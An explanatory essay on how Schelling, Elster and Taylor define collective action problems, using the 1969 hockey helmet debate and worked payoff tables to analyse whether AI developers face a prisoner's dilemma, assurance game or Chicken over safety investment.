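# When Cooperation Depends on Others: Schelling's and Elster's Definitions and Their Use for AI Developers

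## The problem the definitions describe

In a collective action problem, all the members of a group would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each has, or believes there is, a reason to abstain. Whalers who hunt without limit can face one, and so can companies that pollute. Economists, political scientists and philosophers define these problems differently. They disagree mostly about the reason to abstain, and in particular about whether it has to hold no matter what everyone else does.

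The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) uses an example from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, *Newsweek* reported in 1969 on why professionals still played without helmets. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he did not wear one "because the other guys don't." He added that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear them and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Awrey did not.

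AI companies may be in a similar position. Each may prefer that all of them invest properly in safety, but fear losing ground to faster rivals if it does so alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and concluded that responsible development can be a collective action problem.

### What cooperating means for an AI company

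Askell and colleagues define responsible development as building an AI system so that most people would consider its risks of harm tolerable, given how severe the harms would be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. In practice, a company has to test its systems for safety and security and study their likely social effects before release. It also has to be willing to delay a product, or drop a project that fails the tests. Responsibility comes in degrees, but Askell and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no matter to keep the analysis simple.

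Developing AI responsibly also has disadvantages for a company. Testing takes staff and time, a speed limit on a self-driving car makes the car safer but slower, and a company that declines to build a certain facial recognition system forgoes the revenue. The largest disadvantage may be losing a lead, if the first company to release a given kind of system gains customers, data or talent that later ones cannot easily win back. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that a company has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed where being first is worth little. They present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

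In this setting, a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. It abstains (game theorists usually say "defects") when it lets its investment fall below that level. Two companies can cooperate in this sense, for example by both testing their systems thoroughly, and still compete for customers, researchers and the technical lead.

Cooperation that solves a problem for the people involved can still harm outsiders. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, but their customers benefit when the sellers fail to solve it. Schelling made the same point with racketeers who enforce a code of silence. The term "collective action problem" describes the incentives that discourage cooperation, but someone still has to work out what cooperating consists of in each case, as Askell and colleagues did for AI.

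### Payoffs, externalities and equilibria

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. For many purposes only the order of the numbers matters, so 3 is better than 1 but not necessarily three times as good.

Schelling uses "externality" broadly, for any case in which one person's choice matters to another. The other person may care which choice it is; for example, a driver would like everyone else to stay off the road. Or the other person may need to know the choice before making their own, as when two people meet and have to pass on the left or the right. In the helmet story, the players' choices matter to one another in both ways.

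AI development involves two separate externalities. One company's haste puts pressure on its competitors, which creates the problem between companies. An unsafe product can also injure people who never bought it, so the public has a stake in whether the companies solve that problem.

When two companies have two choices each, there are four possible outcomes. The table shows one company's payoff in each outcome, using the letters from Askell and colleagues.

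| | The rival cooperates | The rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | a | b |
| **The company abstains** | c | d |

The company gets *a* when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it abstains alone, and *d* when both abstain. In the games below, the same payoffs apply to the rival, so whenever one company gets *b*, the other gets *c*.

A choice is dominant if it is the best one whatever the others do. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. An outcome is Pareto-inferior, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if some other possible outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none. An equilibrium can also be Pareto-inferior. People can be stuck in an outcome even when they would all prefer another, because no one can bring about the better one alone.

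### Three games

In the **prisoner's dilemma** (a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1), abstaining is dominant, meaning that the company does better by abstaining whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, the company gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by abstaining. If the rival abstains, the company gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by abstaining. The same is true for the rival, so the only equilibrium is for both to abstain. This is Pareto-inferior to both cooperating, since each gets 1 instead of 3.

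Schelling explained the trap by comparing how a company's choice affects itself and its rival. A company that switches from abstaining to cooperating loses 1 or 2 points, depending on what the rival is doing, while the rival gains 3 or 4. Cooperating therefore helps the rival more than it hurts the company that does it, but each company considers only its own loss.

The game got its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had already tested the game in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Any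 payoffs in the order *c* > *a* > *d* > *b* make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In **the assurance game**, or stag hunt (a = 4, b = 0, c = 3, d = 2), a company wants to cooperate if its rival does, because cooperating brings 4 and abstaining only 3. If the rival abstains, the company wants to abstain too, because cooperating brings 0 and abstaining 2, so neither choice is dominant. A company with these payoffs would rather be careful in a careful industry than get ahead by cutting corners, but it fears being the only careful one. The game has two equilibria, one where both companies cooperate and get 4 each, and one where both abstain and get 2 each. The companies can get stuck in the worse one while each waits for the other to cooperate.

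**Chicken** (a = 3, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1) is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. A company does best by abstaining if its rival cooperates (4 rather than 3) and by cooperating if its rival abstains (2 rather than 1). In each equilibrium, one company cooperates and the other benefits without cooperating. These outcomes are not Pareto-inferior, since moving to joint cooperation would lower the abstainer's payoff from 4 to 3. The danger is that both companies abstain in the hope that the other will cooperate, and each gets 1, the worst outcome.

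| Game | a | b | c | d | Best choice if the rival cooperates | Best choice if the rival abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Abstain | Abstain |
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Abstain | Cooperate |

The remedy depends on which of these games people are in. Schelling distinguished improvements that hold once everyone confidently expects them from improvements that need something more, such as coercion or an enforceable contract. In the assurance game, expectation can be enough, because a company that is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to do otherwise. The companies may only need to talk to each other.

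In the prisoner's dilemma the same assurance doesn't help, since a company that is certain of its rival's cooperation still gains 2 points by abstaining. A fine of more than 2 points for abstaining would make cooperating the better choice in both columns. The same fine would also solve the assurance game. Askell and colleagues call the stag hunt the easier problem because anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, while some solutions to the stag hunt don't solve the prisoner's dilemma.

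### Which game the hockey players were in

The remark about "the other guys" fits more than one of these games. If a helmet makes a player less effective, a player gains an edge by going bareheaded even when every opponent wears one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the problem is ridicule, it goes away once everybody wears a helmet, and the players are in an assurance game. *Newsweek*'s players mentioned both worries.

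Schelling also saw that a rule can itself change the payoffs. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Alan Eagleson, who directed the hockey players' association, made a similar argument in 1971, when only about 20 players other than goalkeepers wore helmets by choice, according to Abramson's *Hockey No Game for Sissies*. Eagleson thought that most of the others refused because a helmet would make them seem less rugged, and that under a compulsory rule "nobody would be at a disadvantage."

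The league began requiring helmets in 1979, but players who had already signed a professional contract could opt out. By then most players wore helmets by choice. Barry (2019), in *Helmet Holdouts*, puts the share without helmets in the 1978–79 season at about 30 percent.

A better test came in 1992, when the league made helmets optional again for everyone. The Hockey News' *The NHL's Five Most Memorable Gimmicks from the 1990s* reports that the change was meant to let television viewers recognise the players, and that only five players still went without helmets then. The Hockey News' *First Word The Year Everything Happened* reports that only one player, Greg Smyth, took his helmet off, and that he went back to wearing it after a few games. If playing without a helmet had been the dominant choice, far more players should have taken theirs off.

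That looks like an assurance game that had settled into its better equilibrium, but it does not prove that the players of 1969 were in an assurance game. Thirteen years of compulsory helmets for newcomers had probably changed what players found comfortable and what they thought looked brave, so the payoffs may have changed too.

Some players also doubted that everyone would gain. Bobby Orr, whom Abramson calls the greatest player of the day, expected a helmet to feel unnatural and restrict him. Harold Snepsts, one of the last players to go without a helmet, told Barry that players had started raising their sticks once they wore more protection, and he believed the game had become less safe. For anyone who sees it that way, *a* is no better than *d*, and there is no collective action problem to solve.

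### Two clauses

The rival definitions each have two clauses. The first says that each person is better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone abstains (*a* > *d*). All three games meet this condition, with payoffs of 3 against 1, 4 against 2 and 3 against 1. The second clause is about what each person is tempted to do, and most of the disputes are over this clause.

The social theorist Jon Elster, drawing on Schelling, wrote that each person does better by abstaining "regardless of what others do." The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the three games that meets this condition. Askell and colleagues quote Elster but replace that phrase with "given what we expect others will do."

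*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the temptation even more loosely, requiring only that conflicts in what people regard as their own interest put the better outcome at risk. This includes Chicken, as well as cases in which people would each do best by cooperating but wrongly believe otherwise. The entry excludes pure coordination problems, such as two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different ones, because the friends lack information but their interests do not conflict. The assurance game is hard to place under this definition, because each company has a real reason to abstain as long as it doubts the other, but none once the doubt is gone.

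## The strict definition, under which abstaining pays whatever others do

With two companies, "whatever the others do" covers only two cases, since the rival either cooperates or abstains. For a company with four rivals it covers five, since any number of them from none to all four may cooperate. Abstaining could be the company's best choice when none or all of its rivals cooperate and still be a mistake when only some do. Schelling worked out in 1973 how the prisoner's dilemma applies to larger groups, and Elster's shorter definition draws on that work.

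### Schelling's four conditions

Two questions come up when the group grows. Does each additional cooperator make everyone else better off? And does a person's own best choice stay the same however many of the others cooperate? Schelling tentatively answered yes to both, for the purpose of a definition, and assumed that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. A uniform multi-person prisoner's dilemma then has four conditions:

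1. Each person in the group has the same two choices and the same payoffs.
2. Abstaining is the dominant choice for everyone.
3. Whichever choice a person makes, that person is better off the more of the others cooperate.
4. There is a number *k*, greater than 1, such that *k* or more cooperators do better than if they had all abstained, even when everyone else abstains. Fewer than *k* do not.

The first condition is a simplification, since it rules out a group that mixes large and small whaling fleets. The second makes the definition strict. The third excludes cases where an extra cooperator hinders the others.

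The fourth condition implies that everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal abstention, because *k* can't be larger than the whole group. *k* is also the minimum number of members who must cooperate for those cooperating to benefit. It must be greater than 1, because abstaining would not be the dominant choice for someone who gained by cooperating alone.

### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to do safety work. The work costs the developer that does it 4 and brings each of the five, including itself, a benefit of 2, perhaps because an accident at one would drive customers away from all. If *m* of the others cooperate, a developer that also cooperates gets 2(*m* + 1) − 4, or 2*m* − 2, while one that abstains gets 2*m*.

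| Others who cooperate (m) | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

Abstaining yields 2 more than cooperating in every row, so it is dominant. If all five abstain for this reason, each gets 0, although each would get 6 if all cooperated.

The table also gives *k*, the size of the smallest viable coalition. A lone cooperator gets −2. Two cooperators get 0 each, which is no better than if everyone abstained. Three get 2 each, so *k* is 3.

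The dilemma arises because the work costs the developer 4, which is more than its own benefit of 2 but less than the group's total benefit of 10. A developer that received more than 4 from its own safety work would do it without any help from the others, and if the total benefit were below 4, nobody should do it. This is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common store, the store is multiplied by some factor, and everyone receives an equal share. Here the factor is 2.5, since a contribution of 4 becomes five shares of 2.

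Schelling drew such situations as two curves, with the number of others who cooperate on the horizontal axis and the payoff on the vertical axis. In the example, both curves are straight lines. The one for abstaining rises from 0 to 8, and the one for cooperating rises from −2 to 6. The better choice changes wherever the curves cross, so one choice is dominant exactly when they never cross, as here.

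Both lines rise because each developer gains from the others' cooperation. The lower line ends at 6 on the right, while the upper line starts at 0 on the left, so everyone would rather be at the right. A coalition becomes viable once the lower line rises above 0.

These lines are parallel only because the numbers are simple. Schelling's curves can bend, flatten out or draw apart, as long as they don't fall or cross. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition also requires the group's total payoff to rise with every additional cooperator. The total rises by 6 each time in the example, but in 1973 Schelling left open whether it must always rise. He pointed out that the harm from smallpox vaccination grows in proportion to the number of people vaccinated, while the protection levels off before everyone is vaccinated, so the total may be highest when some people are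 not vaccinated.

### How the definition reached Elster

The argument reached more readers through Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the seventh chapter again starts with the hockey helmet example and plots two payoff curves against the number of people who make one of the choices. An interviewer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gave the title of this later version as "Hockey Helmets, Daylight Saving, and Other Binary Choices".

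The Taipei Times (2005) introduced the book with a puzzle about hockey players, who skate without helmets when left to themselves but almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. If they do vote that way, they prefer everyone cooperating to everyone abstaining, but players in an assurance game would vote for the rule too.

Elster's 1985 definition (*Ethics* 96, p. 139) has two clauses. The first is that each person benefits more from universal cooperation than from universal noncooperation. The second is that "each derives more benefits if he abstains from cooperation, regardless of what others do." Askell and colleagues quote both clauses in a footnote and note that Elster derived them from Schelling's book.

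Elster kept two of Schelling's conditions, the dominant choice and the preference for universal cooperation. They don't require that everyone have the same payoffs, that each extra cooperator help the others, or that there be a number *k*.

Dropping the requirement of identical payoffs makes the definition much easier to apply to real companies. Suppose that safety work costs two of the five developers 3 each and the other three 6 each, while the benefits stay as before. Abstaining is still dominant for all of them, and all of them still gain from universal cooperation (by 7 or by 4), so both of Elster's clauses hold. But there is no longer a single *k*, because whether a coalition is viable now depends on which developers join. The two with low costs can form a viable coalition by themselves, gaining 1 each, whereas a developer with high costs gains nothing until four are cooperating.

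The requirement that every cooperator help the others is also hard to meet in practice. Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) gives the example of isolated acts of rebellion, which may provoke a crackdown on people who took no part. The first few rebels then make everyone worse off, even if a general uprising would benefit everyone. This case violates Schelling's third condition but fits Elster's two clauses.

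The political theorist Michael Taylor used a definition that falls between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added a third requirement to Elster's two, that abstainers always do better when some people cooperate than when nobody does.

The definitions also depend on what goes into a payoff. In the 2007 book, which redraws Schelling's diagram, Elster counts only what a person loses by participating and gains from the result. A striking worker, for example, would weigh the lost wages, the risk of dismissal and the hoped-for raise. People with only these motives will not cooperate if they are fully rational, know this about one another and face the choice only once. Elster calls this a logical truth, not an empirical claim. He believes actual strikes and revolts succeed because some participants have other motives, such as a sense of fairness or fear of being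 shamed.

If payoffs cover everything a person cares about, they include those motives, and abstaining might no longer be dominant. Schelling also noted that if people choose to cooperate, then in a tautological sense cooperating was not the inferior choice, but only because we are now counting things that the payoff curves left out. Anyone who claims that abstaining is dominant for an AI developer therefore has to say whether the payoffs include, for example, the conscience of its staff.

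### Why trust is not enough

As with two companies, trust alone changes nothing here. Each of the five developers gains 2 by abstaining, whatever it expects of the others.

So the remedy has to change the developers' options or their payoffs. Schelling listed coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision on behalf of everyone, and a way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Here a penalty of more than 2 for abstaining would be enough.

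A contract can do the same if it binds the signatories to do safety work only when all five developers sign. When the other four have signed, a developer gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal voids the contract. When any of the others has refused, the developer's signature makes no difference, so signing never leaves it worse off.

A contract that takes effect with only three signatures is easier to bring into force, but it gives developers a new reason not to sign. If exactly two others have signed, a developer gets 2 by signing instead of 0. If three others have signed, it gets 4 by signing but 6 by staying out. Each developer would therefore like to be one of the two left outside, and if too many hold out for that, the contract never takes effect.

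Somebody also has to enforce the contract or collect the penalty. Elster points out that an organisation with the power to punish and reward may itself be the product of earlier collective action, so people who need one may not have one. Promised rewards may not be credible either. Henri IV in 1594 and Charles de Gaulle in 1945, for example, disappointed followers by giving leading posts to officials of the regimes they had defeated. Elster's other exception to the rule that abstaining pays is repeated dealings, where members may cooperate because they fear what the others will do next time.

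### Coalitions and the people outside them

When only some members of a group agree to cooperate, the others gain the most. If three of the five developers do safety work, each of the three gets 2 and each of the two outsiders gets 6. The three may resent this, but they are still better off than with no coalition.

The temptation to leave may grow as the coalition does. In Schelling's whaling example, the more whales the members spare, the more an outsider can catch. Something similar could happen among developers if careful companies lose customers to hasty ones. Suppose an abstainer gets 3 instead of 2 for each cooperating rival. The gain from abstaining is still 2 when no rival cooperates, but it rises by 1 for each rival that does, reaching 6 when all four do. A penalty of 3 would be enough when no rival cooperates but too small once two do.

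In other cases the temptation to abstain shrinks as more people join. If members split the cost of a lighthouse equally, each new member lowers the share that each one pays, so a smaller reward or penalty is enough to bring in the next.

The size of the smallest viable coalition can also depend on the total number of people. For the lighthouse it doesn't, because the light is worth as much to those who pay whether ten other ships use it or a hundred. For the whalers it depends on how many remain outside the coalition, since enough unrestrained whalers will wipe out the gains of any number of restrained ones.

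Schelling also described a harbour that becomes congested when more than 40 vessels use it. If there are 100 shipowners, 90 of them can solve the problem by each operating a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour along with the 10 that belong to owners who don't take part. If there are 120 owners, all of them have to take part, so adding 20 owners raises the number required by 30.

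Both patterns are possible in AI. A safety technique that some developers pay for and publish would be like the lighthouse, because newcomers would not harm the developers who paid for it. An agreement to delay risky products would be more like the whaling quota, because a newcomer could take the business that the members gave up.

A coalition can even be too large. Suppose there are six developers instead of five, with the same costs and benefits. If three of them form a coalition, the other three get 6 each. Those three could do better by forming their own coalition, since all six would then be cooperating and getting 8 each.

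But if the first coalition has four members, the two outsiders get 8 each. Joining as a pair would leave them at 8, so they have no reason to organise, and the four members get only 4 each. All four would have been better off if one of them had stayed out and helped to start a second coalition. Schelling noted that the first coalition could threaten to disband unless the outsiders join, but its members would lose their own 4 each if they carried out the threat.

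Members of an organised group may also decide as a bloc. If the six developers form two blocs of three, and each bloc makes a single choice for all its members, cooperating becomes dominant. When the other bloc cooperates, a bloc's members get 8 each by cooperating and 6 by abstaining. When the other bloc abstains, they get 2 each by cooperating and 0 by abstaining. A bloc's three members together give up 12 to do safety work and gain 18 from it, so cooperating leaves them better off whatever the other bloc does.

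Schelling found that, depending on the payoff curves, each of two equal blocs may do best by cooperating whatever the other does, by abstaining whatever the other does, by matching the other, or by doing the opposite. Organising people into blocs can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game or something like Chicken, or leave it a prisoner's dilemma between larger players.

### Whether abstaining is ever best at every level

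The strict definition has a serious weakness. It excludes any situation in which an individual does better by cooperating at even one level of participation, and real situations often have such a level.

Many benefits arrive only when enough people contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 25 supporters of a candidate who needs 13 votes. A supporter's vote changes the result only if exactly 12 of the others vote. In that case voting is the better choice, so abstaining is not dominant. The game has two kinds of equilibrium, one where nobody votes and one where exactly 13 people do.

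Some examples in this literature fail in the same way. Elster imagines residents who call city hall about a pothole. The first call gives a 40 percent chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70 percent and the third to 80 percent. If each resident values the repair at 10 and the time and trouble of a call at 2, the first call brings the caller an expected benefit of 4 and the second brings 3, so both are worth making for the caller's own sake. The third brings only 1, so from that call on a resident does better to leave the calling to others.

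In Schelling's insecticide example, spraying is pointless if no neighbour sprays, worthwhile if a moderate number do, and unnecessary if nearly all do.

One defence is that these exceptions hardly matter in a large group. *The Commons Dilemma Game* uses the example of a device that reduces a person's pollution. Whether everyone else buys the device or nobody does, one person's choice makes no appreciable difference to pollution, and not buying saves the same amount of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that abstaining "almost dominates" in large elections, because a single voter is so unlikely to decide the result.

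This defence is much weaker when there are only a few AI developers. Suppose each developer loses 4 by doing safety work, everyone gains 12 once a majority does it, and each developer thinks every other one has a 50 percent chance of cooperating. With 25 developers, one developer's work changes the outcome only if exactly 12 of the others cooperate, which has a chance of about 16 percent. The developer therefore gains 1.9 on average from its work, less than the 4 it loses. With five developers, the chance that exactly two of the others cooperate is 37.5 percent, and the average gain is 4.5, more than the loss. So when there are only a few companies, an analyst has to check each level of participation and can't assume that one company makes no difference.

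The number of participants can change the game in another way. Suppose safety work benefits those who do it more as more developers take part, so that with *m* others cooperating, a cooperator gets 3*m* − 6 and an abstainer gets 2*m*. With five developers, abstaining is dominant, although universal cooperation would bring each of them 6 instead of 0. With nine, a developer whose eight rivals all cooperate gets 18 by cooperating and 16 by abstaining, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium and the same formulas produce an assurance game. With three, there is no cooperation problem because universal cooperation brings each developer 0, the same as universal abstention.

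Schelling used such cases to argue that the many-person prisoner's dilemma is a "not very special" part of the larger class of situations in which people acting separately end up with a result that they could all improve on together. It can be just an assurance game with too few people in it. He added that not every prisoner's dilemma would change with more participants. The original five-developer example would not, because its two lines are parallel.

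A better defence of the strict definition is that it picks out the cases where the incentive to abstain is hardest to overcome. A penalty large enough to make cooperation the best choice, however many others cooperate, will work whatever the members believe about one another. Its designer doesn't need to know what each developer expects of its rivals, which may be hard to find out and may change quickly.

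Schelling thought that a group is even harder to organise than under the strict definition when the best result requires a few members to abstain, as with the smallpox vaccine. Such a group has to decide how many members should abstain and which ones, and it may have to compensate the rest.

Preparing for a prisoner's dilemma also has a downside if the developers are actually in an assurance game. If inspectors and penalties reduce each of the five developers' payoffs by 1, universal cooperation brings them 5 each instead of 6. That is worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, where the alternative is 0. In an assurance game, a meeting might have been enough to get them the full 6.

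## Wider definitions that go beyond the prisoner's dilemma

In the same 1985 article as the strict definition, Elster proposed a looser one that requires checking only the two ends of the scale, where everybody cooperates and where nobody does. Taylor (1987) reports it as Elster's weak definition in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*.

Everyone must still prefer universal cooperation to universal abstention. Cooperation must also be "individually unstable", meaning that each person would gain by abstaining while everyone else cooperates, and "individually inaccessible", meaning that nobody would gain by being the first to cooperate when everybody abstains.

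With two companies, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. In the earlier payoff notation, instability means that *c* is higher than *a*, and inaccessibility means that *b* is no higher than *d*. Since *a* must also be higher than *d*, the order is *c* > *a* > *d* ≥ *b*. With a third company, one rival may cooperate while the other doesn't, a case the weak definition doesn't cover.

### A threshold among five developers

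Suppose there are five developers, and safety work achieves nothing unless at least three of them do it, perhaps because customers only trust the industry once most developers test their products. If at least three do the work, all five gain 10, including any that didn't do it. Doing the work reduces a developer's own payoff by 4.

| Others who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from abstaining | Better choice |
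|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | Abstain |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Abstain |

When exactly two others cooperate, a developer's own work completes the majority and raises its payoff from 0 to 6. Abstaining is therefore not dominant, so the strict definition excludes the game. The weak definition includes it because everyone prefers universal cooperation (6) to universal abstention (0), a developer that leaves universal cooperation goes from 6 to 10, and one that starts alone drops from 0 to −4. Schelling's insecticide example, in which spraying is worthwhile only if a moderate number of neighbours spray, fits the weak definition in the same way.

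Including such cases seems right, because five developers who all abstain are as stuck as they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two of them acted together, each would lose 4.

But here, if three developers agree to do the work and trust one another to do it, nobody has to police them, because any one that dropped out would go from 6 to 0. The other two have no reason to join, since they would go from 10 to 6. Any three of the five could form such a group, which makes ten possible groups, and every developer would rather be outside the one that forms. So the developers have to settle who does the work as well as get started. Universal cooperation isn't the best they can do, because two of the five could then stop and gain 4 each while the other three lost nothing.

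### Chicken and the assurance game meet only half of it

Elster conceded that some collective action problems meet only one of the two conditions. In Chicken, cooperation is unstable but accessible, because a company gains both by leaving joint cooperation (4 instead of 3) and by being the first to cooperate (2 instead of 1). In the assurance game, cooperation is stable but inaccessible, because a company loses both by leaving joint cooperation (3 instead of 4) and by being the first to cooperate (0 instead of 2).

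According to Taylor, Elster counted both games as collective action problems, though he thought assurance games "less serious". In another article from 1985, Elster adopted the weak definition and admitted that it did not cover every case people intuitively have in mind.

It is easy to find cases in which the first person to contribute benefits from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who would happily leave the funding of the police to millions of others, but who might join a local vigilante group if there were no police. In Elster's own pothole example, the first call to city hall is also worth making for the caller's own sake. Both cases fail the test of inaccessibility, but people may still contribute too little in them.

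### Taylor's definition

Taylor wanted a definition that would cover everything Elster and others were worried about. Taylor's definition says that a collective action problem exists when individuals acting rationally can bring about an outcome that every one of them likes strictly less than some other possible outcome.

The prisoner's dilemma clearly meets the definition. Chicken is harder to classify, because game theory doesn't settle what a rational player should do. A company convinced that its rival will cooperate has good reason to abstain. If both companies are convinced of this, both abstain and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Taylor holds that rational choices can lead to any outcome of Chicken, including this one, so Chicken meets the definition. The five-developer threshold game does too. A developer that expects the others to abstain is right to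 abstain as well. If all five do so, each gets 0, although any three of them could have given everyone at least 6 by cooperating.

This definition doesn't mention cooperating or abstaining, so it can include cases where the best result requires a few people to abstain, such as smallpox vaccination, without having to decide whether universal cooperation is good enough. The drawback is that whether something is a collective action problem depends on a theory of rationality. Taylor thought no general definition could avoid this.

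The theory matters most for the assurance game. Taylor assumes that when a game has several equilibria and everybody strictly prefers the same one, that one will be the outcome. Two companies in an assurance game would then both cooperate and get 4 each. Rational action wouldn't lead them to the worse outcome, so they would have no collective action problem. The assumption doesn't help the five developers in the threshold game, because they disagree about which three should do the work.

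The exclusion matters to the argument of Taylor's book, which criticizes Hobbes's claim that people need a state to provide peace and other shared goods. If some of those goods involve assurance games, and rational people solve assurance games by themselves, the case for the state is weaker for those goods.

### The risk of being the only one

Taylor's assumption is reasonable if the companies know each other's payoffs and have no doubts about each other's judgement. It looks much less safe once a company has to allow for being wrong.

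Suppose a company believes that its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then brings the company 4*p* on average, while abstaining brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above two thirds, which is the company's trust threshold. A company that puts the chance at 60 percent does better to abstain, even though it would much prefer that both cooperate.

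If being the only careful company becomes more dangerous, so that *b* is −10 instead of 0, the trust threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 percent. Both companies still prefer joint cooperation, by 4 to 2, so Taylor's assumption still predicts it, and would do so however large the loss from being the only careful company became. This is because the assumption compares what people get in each equilibrium and leaves out what they lose if they aim for the better one and the others don't.

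The risk grows with the number of participants. Suppose a company gets 4 only if all four of its rivals also cooperate, and otherwise faces the original payoffs for cooperating or abstaining alone. If it gives each rival an independent 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent, just under the two-thirds threshold. The company would therefore abstain, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to cooperate.

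According to the sociological work on unions that Heckathorn (1996) draws on, if most members believe that few will take part, the belief becomes self-fulfilling and participation spirals downwards. Heckathorn treats this as an assurance game, in which people value acting together and agree on what they want, but will not act unless others do.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Taylor's own text. Taylor argues that political leaders help groups largely by changing what people believe about what others have done and will do, and players in some assurance games need that kind of help. And when rational players manage to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Taylor declines to say that there was never a problem, although he grants that this would be a reasonable way to use the word. If the repeated prisoner's dilemma still counts as a problem, it is hard to see why an assurance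 game should not count because rational players can solve it.

### Leaving the worse equilibrium

Schelling had avoided this difficulty by starting from the outcome people reach. He separated problems that need enforcement from problems that need only confident expectations. The assurance game falls in the second, milder class, but it is still a problem because people "may become trapped" at the worse equilibrium.

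How hard it is for a group to escape a bad choice depends partly on whether people have settled into a habit. Talking may be enough if everyone chooses once and for all. Schelling thought that once the bad choice is established, somebody has to organise a switch, as when a country changes the side of the road it drives on.

A single situation can also belong to both classes, depending on how many people have joined. In the earlier example of nine developers, a developer gets 3*m* − 6 by cooperating and 2*m* by abstaining when *m* others cooperate. Four cooperators get 3 each, which is more than the 0 they would get if everyone abstained, but any one of them could get 6 by leaving. Members of a group of five or six would also gain by leaving. At seven, members no longer gain by leaving, and the two developers still outside would get 15 by joining instead of 14. An agreement could therefore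 need enforcement while it is small but not once it has grown. Schelling saw this as an element of the prisoner's dilemma inside a situation with two equilibria.

In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) study when a group has a tipping set, meaning a subset whose members, once they have all switched, make switching the best choice for everyone else. Their main condition is that each person's gain from switching rises by at least some minimum amount whenever another person switches. They prove that a tipping set leaving out at least two people exists if this condition holds, universal cooperation and universal abstention are both equilibria, and the group is large enough.

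The size of the tipping set depends on how much the first cooperator loses and how much each further cooperator helps. Among the nine developers, the first cooperator loses 6, and each cooperator adds 1 to the others' gain from cooperating. Six cooperators cancel the loss and a seventh makes cooperating worthwhile for the rest, so the set has seven members. If each cooperator added 2, four would be enough.

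In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten people can each keep an old practice or adopt a new one. The new practice gives each user one point for every other person using it. If the old practice is worth 0.5 points, any one person can get the rest to switch by switching first. If it is worth 4, five people have to switch together before the rest will follow.

They also consider ten people who value the old practice differently. It is worth 0.91 points to person 1, 1.82 to person 2, and so on up to 9.1 for person 10. If person 10 switches, the new practice is worth 1 point to everyone else, which is enough for person 1 to switch. It is then worth 2 points to those who remain, which is enough for person 2, and the cascade continues through the whole group. But person 10 ends up with 9 points instead of 9.1. Heal and Kunreuther call the final outcome an equilibrium, yet on these numbers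 person 10 would want to switch back, which they show would set off a cascade in the other direction. So the person whose choice matters most may have the least reason to switch, and would need a small subsidy both to switch and to stay.

A first mover that gains in the end still loses out before anyone follows. Heal and Kunreuther therefore see a role for regulators, who could pay or penalise only the members of a tipping set. When a person's switch affects everyone else equally, the best people to approach are those whose switch raises the others' gain the most.

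Their real cases are suggestive. American companies paid the fixed costs of developing engines and refineries for unleaded petrol, which made it cheaper for other countries to follow. Germany adopted unleaded petrol before Italy, and parts of Italy then offered it before the law required it, because German tourists arrived by car. They also cite Wagner, who concluded from the timing of ratifications that each country's ratification of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer made others more likely to ratify. The timing is weaker evidence than the petrol case, because countries looking at the same science might have ratified close together anyway.

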